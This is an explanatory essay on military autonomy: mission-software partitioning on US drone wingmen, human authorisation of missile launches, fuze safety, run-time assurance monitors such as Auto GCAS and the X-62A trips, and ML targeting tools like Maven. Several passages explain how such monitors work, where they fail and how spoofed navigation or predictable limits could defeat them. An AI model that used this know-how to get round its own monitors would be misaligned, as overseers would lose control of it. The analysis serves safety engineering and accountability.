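On 24 February 2026 a YFQ-44A took off and flew itself to a designated point. There Hivemind, a mission program from the American company Shield AI, took over and completed a series of tests. The aircraft then switched to Lattice, Anduril's own program, which repeated the tests before the aircraft returned and landed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* bases this account on a statement from Anduril and remarks by Helfrich.

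Other aircraft have used the same architecture. Earlier that month the YFQ-42A flew with Sidekick, a program from Collins Aerospace, and carried out commands from an operator on the ground for more than four hours, according to Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*. Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ test aircraft flew with Hivemind and then switched back to Northrop's own software.

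These flights show that programs from competing companies can use the same interface, and that an aircraft can stay under control while one program replaces another. They are weaker evidence that a fault on the mission side cannot spread. To test that, engineers would have to make a mission program freeze, flood the interface with messages or try to write to memory not assigned to it, and the published accounts describe no such test. Partitioning also does not protect against faults on the flight side, where General Atomics found the cause of the YFQ-42A's crash in April.

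It is also unclear how quickly a supplier can move its program to another aircraft. Open Arsenal advertises "hours rather than months". Ben Bradley of Shield AI told Air & Space Forces Magazine that connecting Hivemind to a new type of aircraft takes weeks. Both may be right if the official figure of hours applies only to aircraft for which a supplier has already done that work.

### Who fired the missiles?

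In July 2026, a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert. The missile was inert, according to an Air Force spokesperson in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026), and the target existed only as data. In *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026), Mark Shushnar of Anduril said that Lattice took in a target track, an operator told the aircraft to engage it, and the aircraft fired.

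A person therefore authorised the shot. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026) presents this as a principle of the programme, stating that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". In the same release, General Dale White said the tests showed that the wingmen could carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

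The two statements are compatible if the operator makes the decision and the software then performs the steps. But how much the operator decides depends on how wide the parameters are. An operator who picks one track and orders one missile has made a specific decision. If she could instead approve any hostile track in a large area for the next ten minutes, the software would choose the targets. White did not say what the limits are.

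The YFQ-42A fired its first AIM-120 in November, from an internal weapons bay, and Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* places the shot on the Navy's China Lake range. Rogoway (2026) reports in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* that earlier flights had tested whether the aircraft carried out operators' commands precisely. Neither account names the person who authorised the shot, although Air Force policy implies that someone did. The Air Force scheduled both types of wingman to operate with its existing aircraft in Emerald Flag, a December exercise.

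The July test checked the data link, the release of the missile and the exchange of commands. The operator chose the target, so the test did not assess whether software can do so. Turkish and Australian drones had already gone further in one respect because, according to Trevithick, each had fired at a physical target drone in December 2025.

### How much of the mission software is learned?

Very little is public about which parts of Hivemind, Sidekick and Lattice use machine learning. Officials and journalists call the programs "AI pilots", a phrase that could cover a neural network, a hand-written planner or a mixture of the two. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the programs can learn to fly new aircraft, which might mean retraining a network or just entering new figures for speed and turning performance.

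Jensen said his unit would treat the programs much like student pilots and begin with basics, such as staying inside an assigned airspace and avoiding other aircraft. Engineers can write rules for both tasks, so much of the mission software is probably rule-based. This makes the wingmen better evidence of how an air force separates the two jobs than of how far it trusts learned tactics.

The Gripen E's 2025 flights with Centaur are better evidence about learned tactics, because Helsing says openly that it trained the agent, and Saab keeps the aircraft's flight-critical software separate from it.

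| | Gripen E with Centaur | US drone wingmen |
|---|---|---|
| Person in command | Pilot in the cockpit | Operator at a distance |
| Who controls the interface | Saab | US government |
| Learned tactics | Yes | Not publicly known |
| Weapons | Centaur cued the pilot to fire | An operator ordered the July shot |

The Gripen's pilot is on board and can take the controls immediately after noticing a bad turn. The wingman's operator can intervene only through a working data link, which an enemy will try to jam, so the wingman has to rely more heavily on the checks in its flight autonomy.

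### A small drone with two computers

Cheap quadcopters often divide their software the same way, between two circuit boards. One board, the flight controller, uses a simple processor to read the motion sensors and adjust the motors hundreds of times a second. It usually runs a conventional autopilot program such as PX4 or ArduPilot, both free. The other board, often called a companion computer, runs a neural network on the camera's video.

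Suppose the camera has an 80-degree field of view and produces an image 640 pixels wide, so each pixel covers about an eighth of a degree. The network detects a truck 40 pixels to the right of centre. A short formula converts this to 5 degrees, and the companion computer sends the flight controller a command to turn right by that amount, so the network does not set the speed of any motor.

PX4 lets a companion computer steer the drone only while that computer sends messages at least twice a second. If the computer freezes, the messages stop and the flight controller switches to a fallback, such as hovering or landing. But if the neural network mistakes a school bus for the truck, the messages keep arriving and the drone follows the bus.

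Drone builders put the autopilot and the neural network on separate boards mainly because a proven autopilot costs almost nothing and a neural network needs a different kind of processor. Safety rules have little influence on this design. Losing a $500 drone falls in the lowest class of the US severity scale, although an armed drone could kill its own operators.

### Why a fuze needs two separate signs of launch

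A fuze sets off a warhead, and it should not be able to do so until it is armed, even if other parts of the weapon fail. The American fuze standard, MIL-STD-1316, requires at least two independent safety features, each of which can by itself prevent arming. A different physical condition must unlock each feature, and at least one of those conditions must occur only once the launch has begun. The fuze must also stay unarmed until the weapon is a safe distance from the people who launched it.

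When an artillery shell is fired, for example, its violent acceleration unlocks the first safety feature, and its spin, at thousands of revolutions a minute, then unlocks the second. A shell that falls off a truck may get a sharp knock, but it doesn't spin that fast, so the second feature stays locked.

If each feature fails in one shell in 1,000 and the failures are unrelated, both fail in one shell in a million, which is the highest rate the standard allows before the arming sequence begins. But if one fault, such as a badly made batch, disables both features in one shell in 10,000, both fail about 100 times as often. Designers therefore try hard to keep the two features from sharing parts or causes of failure.

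These rules limit what a learned component can do by mistake. A network's mistaken launch command cannot arm a warhead that is still in its rack, because arming requires acceleration, which the network cannot produce without firing the motor. Once the missile has left, however, the launch conditions are met and the fuze arms normally, even if the target is wrong.

The Air Force's weapons architecture also divides a missile into modules, including the seeker, guidance, autopilot and fuze. Liu and Noble say the safety-critical modules need third-party checks. They also plan to study whether AI could change a missile's guidance laws in flight to compensate for damaged parts. If that AI were a learned component, it would be much closer to the control surfaces than the tactics model in the earlier example. A missile may be a sensible place to try this because it has no crew and is used only once.

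### Faster updates and more suppliers

Besides helping to prevent accidents, separating software lets armed forces update it quickly. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025) calls for "strong isolation" between flight-critical and mission-critical components for this reason. If an enemy introduces a new jammer, the Air Force wants to change its tactics within days, which it cannot do if every change requires repeating the airworthiness work on the flight controls.

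Separation also makes it easier to change suppliers. In June 2026 the Air Force put six companies in a pool for mission autonomy and funded three, Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, to compete. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* describes two six-month rounds, after which the service plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software performs well and meets operators' needs. Anduril's Lattice is a new candidate, since the service was not considering it for this first group of wingmen in February.

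The savings can be large even where no AI is involved. Liu and Noble estimate that a standard interface between aircraft and weapons cuts the time to fit a new weapon from 7.5 years to 1.5 and saves about $22 million, including $19 million in software development. The US Army expects a similar benefit from defined interfaces in its own weapons. *Assured Armaments Reference Architecture (AARA)* (2025) lists less repeat testing and more competition among the advantages.

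These reasons explain much of the split, including why the government owns the interface, publishes the standards and buys mission software separately. They would still apply if all mission software were rule-based, and Saab acted on similar reasons years before Centaur flew.

Safety, rather than speed or competition, explains why learned components belong on the mission side. An air force could also buy flight control software from rival suppliers and let them train it, but it would then have to repeat the airworthiness work after each update, with evidence that developers of learned software mostly cannot supply. Mission software avoids that work only because the aircraft can fly safely without trusting it. Fast updates therefore depend on the safety argument, even when officials mention only speed.

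### A correct message with the wrong meaning

In the earlier example, the tactics model ordered a turn to heading 090. Suppose the enemy is to the west and the model chose east because its training did not include this formation. The message is complete, recent and within limits. The operator has put the program in control, the path stays inside the geozone, and the aircraft can make the turn. All the later steps succeed, and the aircraft flies in the wrong direction.

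Partitioning separates programs, but it does not check whether the data they exchange is correct, and it can't help if both kinds of software use the same bad data. If an enemy feeds false satellite signals to the aircraft's only navigation receiver, the mission software may plan a route over the wrong country, and the flight software, using the same false position, may confirm that the route is inside the permitted area.

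The consequences are worst with weapons. Suppose a learned classifier labels a friendly aircraft "hostile" and mission autonomy passes the label to the operator, who has no other evidence and orders the shot. Every release condition is met, so the weapon software releases the missile, and the fuze detects a real launch and arms. Engineers can add a monitor that overrides dangerous commands. With a terrain map, the monitor could block a turn into a hillside, but to stop this missile it would need an independent way to identify the aircraft as friendly.

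## Can learned software steer if a simple monitor can overrule it?

Engineers can let a learned component steer an aircraft without proving that all its commands are safe, as long as trusted software checks each command and can overrule it in time. With this method, called run-time assurance, engineers rely on proving that a much simpler program is safe, instead of the network, which nobody can fully verify. It works only against dangers that the simpler program can measure.

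### Propose, predict, take over

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the usual parts. A primary controller, which can be a neural network or a human pilot, proposes a command. A backup controller has a safe manoeuvre ready, such as levelling the wings and pulling up. A monitor predicts what would follow from the proposed command, and a switch passes either that command or the backup's to the control surfaces. One common version works like this:

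```
REPEAT many times a second:
    next = the state the aircraft would reach under the proposed command
    path = the predicted recovery by the backup, starting from next
    IF   every point on path is safe
    AND  path ends in a state the aircraft can safely keep up
    THEN carry out the proposed command
    ELSE carry out the backup's command
```

The monitor has to predict accidents because one can become unavoidable before it happens. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles an hour, which can no longer stop in time. The recovery also has to end in a safe state, such as a car being parked or an aeroplane circling over a clear area.

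If a command passes the check, the aircraft can recover from the state that command leads to. On the next cycle, either the new command also passes, or the backup starts the recovery that the monitor has already checked. The aircraft can therefore always recover, however bad the network's commands are, as long as it could recover at the start, the sensors are right, and it flies as the monitor predicts.

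Because the monitor doesn't depend on the network's internal workings, developers can retrain the network without verifying the monitor again. They still have to verify the monitor, the switch and usually the backup as flight-critical software, and partition them from the network. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that run-time assurance should add to engineers' confidence in a primary controller, not replace that confidence.

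The version with a switch is called the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed it in the 1990s so that engineers could try new control software in a running system and fall back on the old software if the new software misbehaved. ASTM International, an American standards body, later based F3269 on it. F3269 was the first industry standard for run-time assurance in uncrewed aircraft, and its design can include several backups, such as one that avoids the ground and another that avoids no-fly zones. A revision allowed filters that adjust a command instead of replacing it. Such a filter picks the safe command closest to the proposed one, which keeps the aircraft from jolting between two controllers but requires more computing.

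Several backups can conflict. If an aircraft is about to both hit a hill and cross a boundary, a system that handles the most urgent danger first may avoid the hill by crossing the boundary. A single program that accounts for both dangers could find a better manoeuvre, but Hobbs and colleagues say it costs much more and takes longer to build.

Even the backup can be a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) checks the backup during operation instead of proving it safe in advance. The backup proposes a complete recovery, and the monitor checks it. If a later proposal fails the check, the aircraft follows the last one that passed. In the paper's case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though they sometimes gave unsafe commands. The monitor and its model of how the aircraft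 flies must still be trustworthy.

Under the American safety standard MIL-STD-882E, a network that a monitor can overrule is in software control category 2. If it could cause a Catastrophic mishap, it needs the same analysis as a network that nothing can stop. Even if a programme could argue for category 3, it would still have to analyse the network's design. A monitor is more likely to help if it is treated as the special architecture that the Air Force's 2022 advisory mentions, with criteria tailored to it.

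### How high must the monitor take over?

In a simplified example, an aircraft dives at 200 metres a second, 30 degrees below the horizontal, with its wings level. The backup pulls up at 5 g. One g offsets gravity and the other four curve the aircraft's path upward.

```
radius of the arc      = v² / (g(n − 1)) = 200² / (9.81 × 4) ≈ 1,020 m
height lost in the arc = 1,020 × (1 − cos 30°)               ≈   137 m
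height lost in a half-second delay = 200 × sin 30° × 0.5     =    50 m
total                                                        ≈   187 m
```

The delay covers the time needed for computing and for the wings to build up lift. The calculation assumes constant speed. It slightly overstates the height lost because gravity pulls less directly against the turn while the aircraft is still pointing down.

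Suppose the monitor runs ten times a second, so the aircraft descends 10 metres between checks. The floor is the lowest height the engineers allow. At 205 metres above it, the network commands a further dive. This would take the aircraft to 195 metres, and a recovery from there would bottom out 8 metres above the floor, so the monitor allows the command. At the next check, the network's command would take the aircraft to 185 metres. A recovery from there would go 2 metres below the floor, so the backup takes over at 195.

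Those figures assume perfect measurements and a perfect model. A real monitor has to allow for errors in both, and the allowances add up.

| What the monitor must allow for | Height lost in the arc | Height lost in the delay | Takeover height above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 137 m | 50 m | 187 m |
| The aircraft may be flying 10% faster than measured | 165 m | 55 m | 220 m |
| The ground may also be 30 m higher than the map shows | 165 m | 55 m | 250 m |
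| The aircraft may also manage only 4 g | 220 m | 55 m | 305 m |

The monitor prevents the network from steering in a layer of air 118 metres deep. If the measurements are right, the aircraft could recover from anywhere in that layer, but the monitor has to allow for errors in them. In this dive, it takes over about 1.2 seconds earlier than necessary. Better sensors and maps would make the layer thinner without any change to the network.

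### The F-16's ground collision system

Auto GCAS, the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, is a rule-based monitor that can overrule the primary controller, a human pilot. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed it with Lockheed Martin, it relies on satellite navigation and a digital terrain map. When the predicted recovery path would enter a buffer above the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

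In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues report that his F-16 dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Its designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system must not act during aerial refuelling or landing, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one by hand, or turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues say this ranking was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch it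 off.

The designers therefore had to define a nuisance pull-up. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers used the results to decide that a pull-up is not a nuisance if it starts within 1.5 seconds of the last moment at which it would still work, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

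In the example dive, the aircraft descends 150 metres in 1.5 seconds, so the monitor should take over between 187 and 337 metres. The most cautious figure in the table, 305 metres, is within that range. If the map could be wrong by 80 metres instead of 30, that figure would fall outside the range, and engineers would have to accept either nuisance pull-ups or some risk of hitting the ground.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves and 13 pilots. Neither count is dated, and one may be newer. AFRL says that 75% of F-16 deaths came from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground and that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. The 98% figure is the developer's claim, and there seems to be no public count of nuisance pull-ups to compare with the saves.

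The saves are strong evidence that a simple monitor can rescue a fighter from its pilot's mistakes, but weaker evidence that it can do the same for a learned controller. Pilots fear the ground and normally stay well away from the monitor's limit, whereas an agent trained to win may fly along it for minutes at a time. Each approach to the limit is another chance for a measurement error to make the monitor fail.

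### NASA's adaptive F-15

Learned software helped steer a fighter in the 2000s, when NASA modified an F-15 so that a neural network could correct its control laws in flight. The network kept learning during flight and was meant to compensate if damage changed how the aircraft responded.

In one series of tests, NASA's engineers simulated a jammed tail surface while the pilot tried to hold formation with another aircraft. The network generally improved the aircraft's response in pitch. In roll, however, the pilot and the aircraft tended to overcorrect for each other, and the wings rocked from side to side.

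The pilot could overrule the network by returning to the conventional control laws. That was a sound backup because the damage was simulated. The network would be needed most after real damage, but the conventional laws might then be unable to fly the aircraft. The tests also could not show whether an aircraft without a pilot would detect the rocking and switch the network off.

### The X-62A dogfights

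The X-62A VISTA is an F-16 that the US Air Force has rebuilt to test control software. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, used it in its Air Combat Evolution programme. The programme's early agents had won all five of their simulated fights against human pilots, but they had not yet been trained to follow safety rules. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) dates their first flights in the aircraft to December 2022.

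The X-62A made 21 test flights by September 2023. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights. That September, the aircraft spent two weeks in mock dogfights with a crewed F-16. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the two jets passed within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour. Officials declined to say how often the AI agents won, and said the purpose was to show that such tests could be safe.

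Two pilots on board could disengage the agent, and the aircraft also has automatic "safety trips" that disconnect experimental software. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a hypothetical formation flight, treats these trips as a second switching monitor, behind one built specifically for collisions and boundaries. Its test plan includes flights where a scripted controller replaces the neural network, so that engineers can test the monitor separately.

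Bill Gray, one of the safety pilots, told The Air Current that the trips were disconcerting but protected the aircraft so well that testers rated every flight "low risk", even with "completely unproven robots" at the controls. An official quoted by AFRL said the trips let the team change an agent and fly it again within hours. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports almost daily reprogramming. Being able to change the software this quickly is the clearest practical benefit of a monitor, because conventional flight software would need extensive retesting after each change.

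The pilots never had to use their safety switch in the dogfights, but the switch was only one of the safety layers, and the published accounts don't say how often the automatic trips disconnected an agent. The pilots' record is therefore weaker evidence of how well the agents flew than it is often taken to be. Even 21 flights without a takeover would be compatible with a takeover rate as high as 13% per flight, at 95% confidence. That calculation also assumes the software stayed the same throughout, but it changed between flights.

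A monitor can also keep an aircraft safe while the agent flies badly. Shield AI, which supplied some of the agents, writes in *Autonomy for the World* that pilots found its agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb linking closing speed to range, and engineers added it to the training. The company also found that simulation did not exactly match real flight.

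The fights were less demanding than combat in several ways. Shield AI's criteria for stopping a fight included an aircraft dropping below 10,000 feet, more than ten times the height that the example dive needed, and the aircraft coming within 1,000 feet of each other. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the X-62A leaves out real-world sensors, contested environments and opponents who do not cooperate.

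Later work has tested the monitor itself. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes X-62A flights in September 2024 with a filter that smoothly blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. The flights completed all 14 test points, including some in which pilots deliberately tried to breach the safety limits. Because a human was the primary controller, the flights do not show how the filter would handle a neural network's mistakes. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tests a related method on a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulated X-62A. Aerospace America reports that in another series of real flights, AI agents evaded simulated missiles, and the crew took over when a run ended or the agent exceeded its safety limits.

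### AI agents on ordinary F-16s

DARPA (2026) announced on 16 July that an AI agent had flown a more ordinary F-16. A kit called VENOM connects the agent to the aircraft's flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. The agent is part of AIR (Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements), DARPA's follow-on programme. According to Aerospace America, a test pilot took off on the first such flight, handed control to the agent, and took control back to land.

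The pilot stays in the cockpit and can take over with a switch. It is less clear what automatic protection there is. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Air Force advances VENOM programme to test autonomous capabilities* says tests before the flights were meant to confirm that the agent's commands could not exceed the aircraft's flight limits or endanger the pilot. The F-16's own limits presumably also apply, since the core software is unchanged.

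VENOM should give learned agents more realistic information. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who ran the programme, told Aerospace America that agents on DARPA's earlier X-62A flights had "perfect" information and worked with simulations instead of live sensors. On the VENOM aircraft they will use the same sensors as human pilots, with the same gaps in what they know. This also affects the monitor, because keeping two aircraft apart is simple when both report their exact positions but much harder when one is an unfriendly aircraft tracked by radar.

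DARPA plans to begin with dogfights, move to fights beyond visual range, and then add aircraft until four fly against four. Weapons will remain simulated. The agents are then supposed to move to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which have no cockpit. Valpiani said in DARPA's announcement that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform and whether it can be trusted in war.

Testers cannot answer those questions from the July flights, and even the full campaign will leave one unanswered. As long as a pilot is on board, they can observe how often she intervenes, but not what would have happened without her. They could partly address this by recording every takeover, by the pilot or by the software, and working out afterwards whether the automatic backup alone would have saved the aircraft.

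### "This is a lawful target"

A monitor needs a rule that a computer can check against measurements. Hobbs and colleagues write such rules as quantities that must never fall below zero. For two aircraft that must stay 30 metres apart, the rule is:

```
distance between the aircraft − 30 ≥ 0
```

Engineers can calculate the distance, predict how it will change and prove that a manoeuvre keeps it above 30 metres. They can use the same approach to guard against many kinds of crash, but against few of the ways an aircraft can kill the wrong people.

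| Rule | What the monitor has to measure | Can it check the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Stay above the floor | Position, speed, height of the terrain | Yes, if the map and navigation are good |
| Stay inside the permitted area | Position | Yes, unless an enemy falsifies the navigation signal |
| Keep away from another aircraft | Position and movement of both | Yes, if the sensors can track the other aircraft |
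| Do not fire at an aircraft that answers as friendly | Transponder reply | Partly, since a friendly transponder may be broken |
| Fire only at a lawful target | Who the target is, what it is doing, who else is nearby, what the attack would achieve | No |

The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians and surrendered soldiers. They also forbid attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. No sensor measures surrender or military advantage, and nobody has written a formula that reliably derives them from a camera image.

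When software selects targets, the backup is usually simple, because the weapon can stay unfired, but there is no simple monitor to check whether a target is right. Engineers could use a second neural network to check the first one's targets, but the second would need the same proof that they could not produce for the first, and fog or camouflage might fool both. A simple monitor can still enforce parts of the decision, for example by blocking shots outside an area or near a known hospital. Such limits reduce the harm a bad classifier can do, but it can still choose the wrong target within them.

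In flight, the monitor can correct a bad command a tenth of a second later. A monitor for weapon release has to judge the command correctly before the missile is fired, because the missile may be impossible to call back.

### The price of a false takeover

A false pull-up is an annoyance in peacetime, but in combat it can break off an attack, spoil an escape from a missile, or lift the aircraft into view of enemy radar. Over flat ground, a radar at ground level can see an aircraft at 60 metres from about 32 kilometres away, and one at 150 metres from about 50. At 250 metres a second, the higher aircraft comes into view more than a minute earlier. Auto GCAS has a second setting for low flying, with smaller buffers, which causes fewer nuisance pull-ups but gives less protection.

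An enemy could also exploit the monitor. An opponent who discovered that a drone always broke off pursuit at a certain height could escape by diving below that height. False navigation signals could make the monitor pull the drone up over flat ground, or fail to pull it up before a hill. Designers can vary the limits and compare several sensors, but these defenses make the monitor more complicated and therefore harder to verify.

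A human pilot can reduce these problems by cancelling a false recovery, choosing the smaller buffers or turning the system off. Pilots came to trust Auto GCAS partly because they had these powers. If a learned agent had them, the monitor would no longer limit it. A remote operator could have them instead, but only while the data link works. So an uncrewed aircraft needs a more reliable monitor than the F-16's, unless the air force accepts losing some missions to false alarms.

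The F-16's ranking of requirements also assumes there is a pilot. When a subsystem fails, Auto GCAS disengages and the pilot keeps flying. If a monitor over a learned agent disengaged in the same way, it would leave the aircraft under the control of software that nobody could verify. The monitor would instead have to hand control to the backup, which might have to fly home using only the sensors that still worked.

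## What is machine learning trusted to do, and is it only support?

Most military machine learning does work such as flagging worn parts, sorting pictures, identifying radars and drafting plans, and a person decides what to do with the result. Because it doesn't steer anything, it doesn't need a monitor to overrule it. Armed forces accept errors in this work that they would never accept in flight control. But the harm an error can do varies enormously among these tasks, some of which help to decide who gets attacked.

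### A worn pump and a parked launcher

Predictive maintenance, in which a model flags parts that are likely to fail soon, is the least controversial use. Defense Daily's *Air Force to Add 12 Weapons Systems for AI/ML-Informed Predictive Maintenance* describes a US Air Force plan to extend one such programme to a dozen more weapons systems, including the F-15 fighter, the B-52 bomber and the C-17 transport. However, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Military Readiness* (2022) that the US services had made limited progress with predictive maintenance and did not consistently track how well it worked.

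A hypothetical example shows why errors do little harm here. A model monitors 10,000 pumps, of which 100 will fail within a month. It correctly flags 90 of those, but also flags 99 of the 9,900 sound pumps, or 1%. Technicians open all 189 flagged pumps and find that more than half are fine. The air force wastes some working hours, but it catches 90 failures by opening fewer than 2% of its pumps.

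If a model with the same error rates examines satellite pictures of 10,000 vehicles, 100 of which are missile launchers, it flags 90 launchers and 99 harmless lorries and buses. Armies want such tools because studying 189 pictures instead of 10,000 saves an analyst a great deal of time. But anyone who attacks a flagged vehicle without checking it is more likely than not to hit a lorry or bus.

The ten failing pumps that the model missed are no less likely to be found than before if technicians keep to their old inspection schedule and use the model only to add inspections. But if the air force saves money by inspecting only what the model flags, the model has taken over a safety-critical job, even though it still only produces a list.

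### Maven

The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, is the best-known military tool for finding targets. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* summarises how Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described its use in 2026. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It then identified the unit best placed to strike each target and generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. Stanley is a government official, but he was speaking at a Palantir event.

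*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) puts the accuracy of Maven's object recognition at roughly 60%. Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024) reported that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, whose accuracy fell below 30% in snow. These figures are more credible because they do not come from the vendor, but they may be out of date. They also do not show how often Maven labels something harmless as a target, which is what an analyst most needs to know.

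Given those figures, the Army would choose Maven for its speed rather than for how well it identifies objects. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that about 20 people using Maven in the 18th Airborne Corps could do targeting work comparable to that of a cell of some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps aimed to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss, which would give each of 20 people 72 seconds per decision.

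### Radar signals, battle plans and debriefings

Combat aircraft carry receivers that detect enemy radars. Each radar's pulses have a characteristic frequency, length and spacing, which the receiver conventionally looks up in a library of known radars. This works well until an enemy uses a mode saved for wartime, which the library lacks. A neural network may still recognise the signal's family, or pick the signal out of heavy noise. Academic papers commonly report accuracies above 90%, but mostly on simulated signals, and armed forces tend to keep their results on real signals secret.

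Planning software proposes courses of action, which are alternative ways to carry out a mission. The US Air Force tested some in 2025 in a series of experiments called DASH. It reported that 97% of the best software's plans were viable, compared with 48% of those from human teams, who took about 19 minutes. In September 2025, a general involved in the series told reporters that the software was much faster but some of its plans would not have worked. The Air Force scored its own experiment, and the plans were judged without being tested against an enemy. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes a system of this kind but acknowledges that problems with explainability, security and robustness still limit the use of AI in mission-critical work.

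Language models also help staff to search and summarise documents. MIT Lincoln Laboratory has built a tool called ARCADE that uses one to debrief pilots, for the Air Force unit that experiments with drone wingmen. It reads the mission plan and the flight data, and pilots can then question it about the drone's flight as they would question another pilot. The unit has a prototype to test. The laboratory has given no accuracy figure, and the programme's leader, Andrew Heier, lists hallucination, in which a model invents facts, among the obstacles. Pilots could find the same answers in the raw data, but a debriefing can involve dozens of questions, so the tool saves time only if they don't check every answer.

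### When is an error tolerable?

People who defend these uses usually give some mix of four reasons: a person can check the output, mistakes can be undone, there is time to do both, and nobody has written rules that do the job as well.

| Use | Can a person check it? | Can a mistake be undone? | How much time is there? | Is there a rule-based alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting wear | Yes, by inspecting the part | Usually, unless a missed fault causes a crash | Days or weeks | Yes, fixed inspection intervals |
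| Sorting imagery | Yes, by looking at the picture | Yes, until someone acts on it | Minutes to days | Not a good one |
| Nominating targets | Only with other, current evidence | No, once the weapon hits | Seconds to days | Partly, for targets that are already on a list |
| Identifying a radar | Hardly, during a flight | Not if a missile is on its way | Seconds | Yes, for known radars |
| Proposing plans | Yes, if the staff know the ground | Yes, until the orders go out | Minutes to days | Partly |
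| Debriefing | Yes, against the flight data | Yes, though a false lesson may stick | Hours | Partly |

Maintenance, debriefing and the first sorting of imagery do well on the first three conditions. Radar identification does badly on them, although it sounds like routine technical work. If a pilot has to turn at once when the receiver reports a missile radar, the network is giving a warning that the American safety standard places in category 2. The network would then need nearly as much evidence as software that controls the weapon.

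The fourth reason differs from the others. The fact that no rule can recognise a tank explains why an army would use a network, but it doesn't make the network's mistakes less harmful. If neither rules nor a network can do a job well enough, an army could also decide that a person should keep doing it slowly.

Target nomination depends almost entirely on the first condition, a good human check, because a mistake cannot be undone and time is often short.

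### Khlaaf's argument

Heidy Khlaaf is a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that the debate on AI and national security has concentrated on whether models might one day help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and has neglected intelligence, surveillance and targeting, where armed forces already use AI and failures can kill civilians. They explicitly classify military AI systems as safety-critical.

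Developers of other safety-critical systems must make a narrow claim that tests could disprove, then supply evidence for it. For a targeting tool, the claim might be that, given daylight pictures less than a week old, it labels at most one civilian building in 10,000 as military. Testers could refute that claim, but not a claim that the tool "supports faster decisions", which would be true even of a fast tool that was usually wrong. Khlaaf and her co-authors say that promoters of military AI have neglected to make testable claims about its fitness for the job.

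Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West took the argument further in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They write that the Israeli military has used undertested AI to recommend targets in Gaza, and that its performance would fail the standard safety processes of other fields. One of their examples is the use of language models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, although such models are known to be less accurate in Arabic than in English. These errors can accumulate. If a translation is right 90% of the time, and a second model that reads it is also right 90% of the time, both are right only 81% of the time.

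A function is safety-critical if its failure could kill people. When an armed force attacks targets that a tool recommends, a wrong recommendation can kill people, so the tool's function is safety-critical even if the tool is called "decision support." The only possible exception is when a person reliably catches the tool's errors, and that reliability has to be shown with evidence.

This argument seems right, and it fits the American standard, since a list of targets could plainly count as a "safety-critical item", but it doesn't settle how good the tool has to be. Human analysts also put the wrong buildings on target lists, and an army that replaced a flawed tool with a worse human process would kill more people. Khlaaf's demand for a testable claim is still reasonable, because without one nobody can tell which process is worse.

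### "The commander decides"

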